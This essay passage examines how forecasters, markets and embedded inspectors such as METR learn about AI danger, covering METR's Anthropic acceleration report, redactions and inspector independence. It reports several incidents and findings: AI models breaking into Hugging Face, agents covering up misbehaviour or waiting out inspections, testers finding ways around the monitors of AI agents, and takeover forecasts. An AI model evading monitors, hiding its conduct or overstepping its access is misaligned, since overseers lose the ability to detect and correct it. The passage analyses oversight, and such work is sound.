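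The stakes were also small. A participant could expect at most about $10,000 for months of work on many subjects, while a few new Polymarket accounts made about $1 million betting on American strikes on Iran. An organizer could offer larger prizes, but reciprocal scoring would not reward anyone for knowing something the others did not.

Prices also keep changing, whereas participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) partly remedied this in November 2025 by launching the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts questions roughly every month to 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Asking repeatedly can show how expert opinion responds to new models, much as a price would. The panel will be less useful for finding out about a failed safety test that a company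 has kept secret, because a member who worked there could raise their own forecast but could not tell the other 338 why.

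## What inspectors inside AI companies can learn

Unlike a panel of forecasters, an inspector inside an AI company can ask to see the result of a secret safety test. Many of the important facts about AI danger are held in a few places, which weakens Hayek's objection to central offices.

### Who has the facts

Only the developers know how their unreleased models perform, how they are trained and what work they do. Staff are not allowed to publish this information or trade on it, and without it even careful outsiders can be misled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. When the unreleased models are added, the pace appears to have risen. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected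 a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year.

However, facts are also dispersed inside a company, which creates a smaller version of Hayek's problem. One Anthropic researcher recalled that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for faster progress. The staff did not agree on how much AI was helping. Companies have no internal price that would combine what their employees know.

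Nobody knows some of the facts that matter most. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests. Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit that does most of this inspecting, and thinks evaluators should spend less time verifying companies' claims and more time producing evidence.

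### The arrangements made in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

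Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee level" access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may tell the public what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

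NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judges these terms much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for useful work that nobody had forced it to allow. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it leaves the public uninformed in the meantime.

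OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know them.

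### METR's finding of 5 November

METR's most striking result came from an investigation at Anthropic that began on 12 August, two months before the October announcement, and ended on 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

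They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have answers that somebody can clearly mark right or wrong, so the finding may not extend to open-ended work. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

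| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR could not have done this from outside Anthropic. It needed the scores of unreleased models, and the dates when Anthropic's staff got access to them, to place them on the same timeline as the public models. Data on computing power let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR was much less confident in attributing roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance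 to try the unreleased models itself.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

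Outsiders can at least compare the published figures with each other. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is compatible with overall progress having only doubled. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work, and more once they had used up the easy ideas. Cotra did not see the unredacted report and calls the estimate very uncertain.

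Inspectors also saw how the company's private account differed from its public one. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

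### Did any price show it?

Market prices probably did not reflect METR's findings before METR published them, though nobody seems to have tested this systematically. Anthropic had no listed shares until two weeks after publication. Bond investors do react to new models, but they could hardly react to models that nobody outside the company had seen.

Revenue was the most visible public clue. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this reflected the growing weight of Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, an annual rate of only 4.4-fold, and traders in prediction markets marked the company down on the news. They may have judged its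 business correctly, but anyone who used that price to track the speed of its research would have concluded that the research was slowing down, just as METR was finding that it was speeding up.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares could read METR's report before the listing. Anthropic warned in its early November filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and said in an amended version on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both versions were public before the company set its final price range, so comparing the offer price with that range does not isolate their effect. Even a clear jump in the share price could have reflected hopes of profit alone.

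The report changed some forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several forecasters who reconsidered when they expect very powerful AI, including Paul Christiano, who now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument had changed hardly anyone's forecast. Facts from inside a company may be more persuasive than arguments about facts that everybody already has, although the forecasters Mowshowitz describes mostly took the danger seriously already.

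### The case against relying on inspectors

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in the same building as some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal powers and does not need the bank's permission to return.

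This is a fair description of METR's legal position, but its record so far does not look like a captured inspector's. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. The real test will come when METR publishes something that seriously threatens the company's sales. Listed companies have more reason than private ones to fear such a report.

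Inspectors' knowledge is also limited, because they rely on records that the company chose to keep and on people who agree to talk. After reviewing Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, METR said its methods would not hold up against a developer determined to game them. Even figures that a company reports honestly can be misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a July note, METR (2026) said such counts may exaggerate progress because AI may write longer code for the same job and researchers may produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Only somebody close to the work can tell how much of the extra code is useful.

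But inspectors can also discover things that nobody in the company knew. METR lists two three-week exercises this year in which testers looked for ways around the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies, and at OpenAI they also found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors it for its most capable models. Hayek credited competition with this kind of discovery, but here people whose job was to look for faults made the discoveries.

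A regulator or a dominant inspector can also spread one mistake across a whole industry, as the Recourse Rule may have done with mortgage securities. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both. Hiring more inspectors helps most when they use different methods. Suppose each inspector misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, three inspectors all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose they all use a method that cannot detect 20% of flaws, and each overlooks one in eight of the rest. Each still misses a flaw 30% of the time, but all three miss it about 20% of the time.

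An inspector that collects several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. In 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and later tried to access its internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

METR's response is an example of what the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky recommended. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. Nobody can list all the dangers of a new technology in advance. Many people experimenting separately will run into more of them than a central office could foresee, usually while the damage is still small, and what they learn helps them cope with later surprises. Wildavsky called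 this ability to cope and recover resilience, and contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent harm. A rule that forbids trials until someone proves them safe also blocks discoveries that would have reduced other dangers.

Like Hayek, Wildavsky relied on dispersed knowledge. He still accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. His argument is strongest for dangers that are hard to predict, which seem to include most of those from AI, but it requires somebody to survive the error.

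Suppose each new design for an AI system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of the others. The table compares a world in which every company must use the same design with one in which twenty companies each use their own.

| Kind of flaw | One design for everyone | Twenty different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Harms only the company and its customers | 10% chance that everyone suffers it | About two companies suffer it and the rest learn from them |
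| Kills everyone, without warning | 10% chance of extinction | 88% chance of extinction |
| Kills everyone, but 95% of such flaws first cause a small failure that makes the company stop | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Variety is valuable in the first row for the reason Wildavsky gave, but disastrous in the second, where one fatal mistake anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe. Twenty designs would be as safe together as the single one only if competition made each about nineteen times safer. Small failures greatly reduce the danger in both rows, so much depends on how often they come before large ones and whether anyone acts on them.

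Recent events give Wildavsky some support on both points. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and nobody was killed. By late September, after this and other incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. METR had investigated the break-in, and a House committee had questioned the organizations involved. METR's president testified to the Senate at the end of the month. Researchers had warned of such behaviour for years, but planning ahead had not produced as quick a response.

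People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, as NASA's managers did when they took the O-rings' survival as proof of safety. AI adds another problem, because the system that fails may hide the evidence. METR warned in October that AI agents were beginning to cover up misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system. Unlike an O-ring, a capable AI system might be able to wait until inspections end before it misbehaves. If so, a long run without small failures is much weaker evidence of safety.

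### Gradual release

*Planning for AGI and Beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) defends releasing AI gradually on similar grounds. If each public model is only slightly stronger than the last, people encounter its failures while those are still manageable, and governments have time to adapt. Millions of users will find faults that no testing team would think of. A company that worked in secret for years and then released something far more powerful would give everyone else no chance to learn. This is a good argument against secrecy, and users' dispersed knowledge does matter.

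The case for gradual release depends on the public models being close to the strongest ones. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and users cannot find the faults of a model they have never seen. Faster research also makes each release a larger step. If a company releases a model every two months and its research speed doubles, each release contains as much progress as four months used to bring. Gradual release therefore needs either inspectors for unreleased models or a rule that limits how far internal models may get ahead of public ones.

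### Publishing evidence and protecting witnesses

Inspectors and markets can complement each other. Insurers could base premiums on published inspection reports, and traders could use the reports to price contracts on survivable accidents. But if a report gives a verdict without the evidence for it, insurers and traders must all rely on one organization's judgement, which a market is supposed to avoid.

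Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, and scientists who have little to gain from faster AI could join the discussion. Readers could also see which evaluators did careful work, which matters because evaluators, unlike traders, do not automatically lose money when they are wrong. But Anthropic's objection is serious, because if the redacted details would help rivals speed up, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was investigating. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report. If officials read it confidentially, someone besides METR and Anthropic could at least judge the evidence.

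OpenAI has chosen assessors with different specialities, which is a reasonable protection against shared blind spots. Goodfire, for example, studies what happens inside a model, while Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour. But if each assessor has a separate subject, only one may be checking any particular danger, so some overlap would be worth paying for. Inspectors would also be harder to dismiss if the law guaranteed their access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support inspectors, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

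Inspectors cannot read everything, so they depend on staff to tell them where to look. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had nobody outside the chain of command to call. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, forbids them to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to superiors, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a failed test might not be protected.
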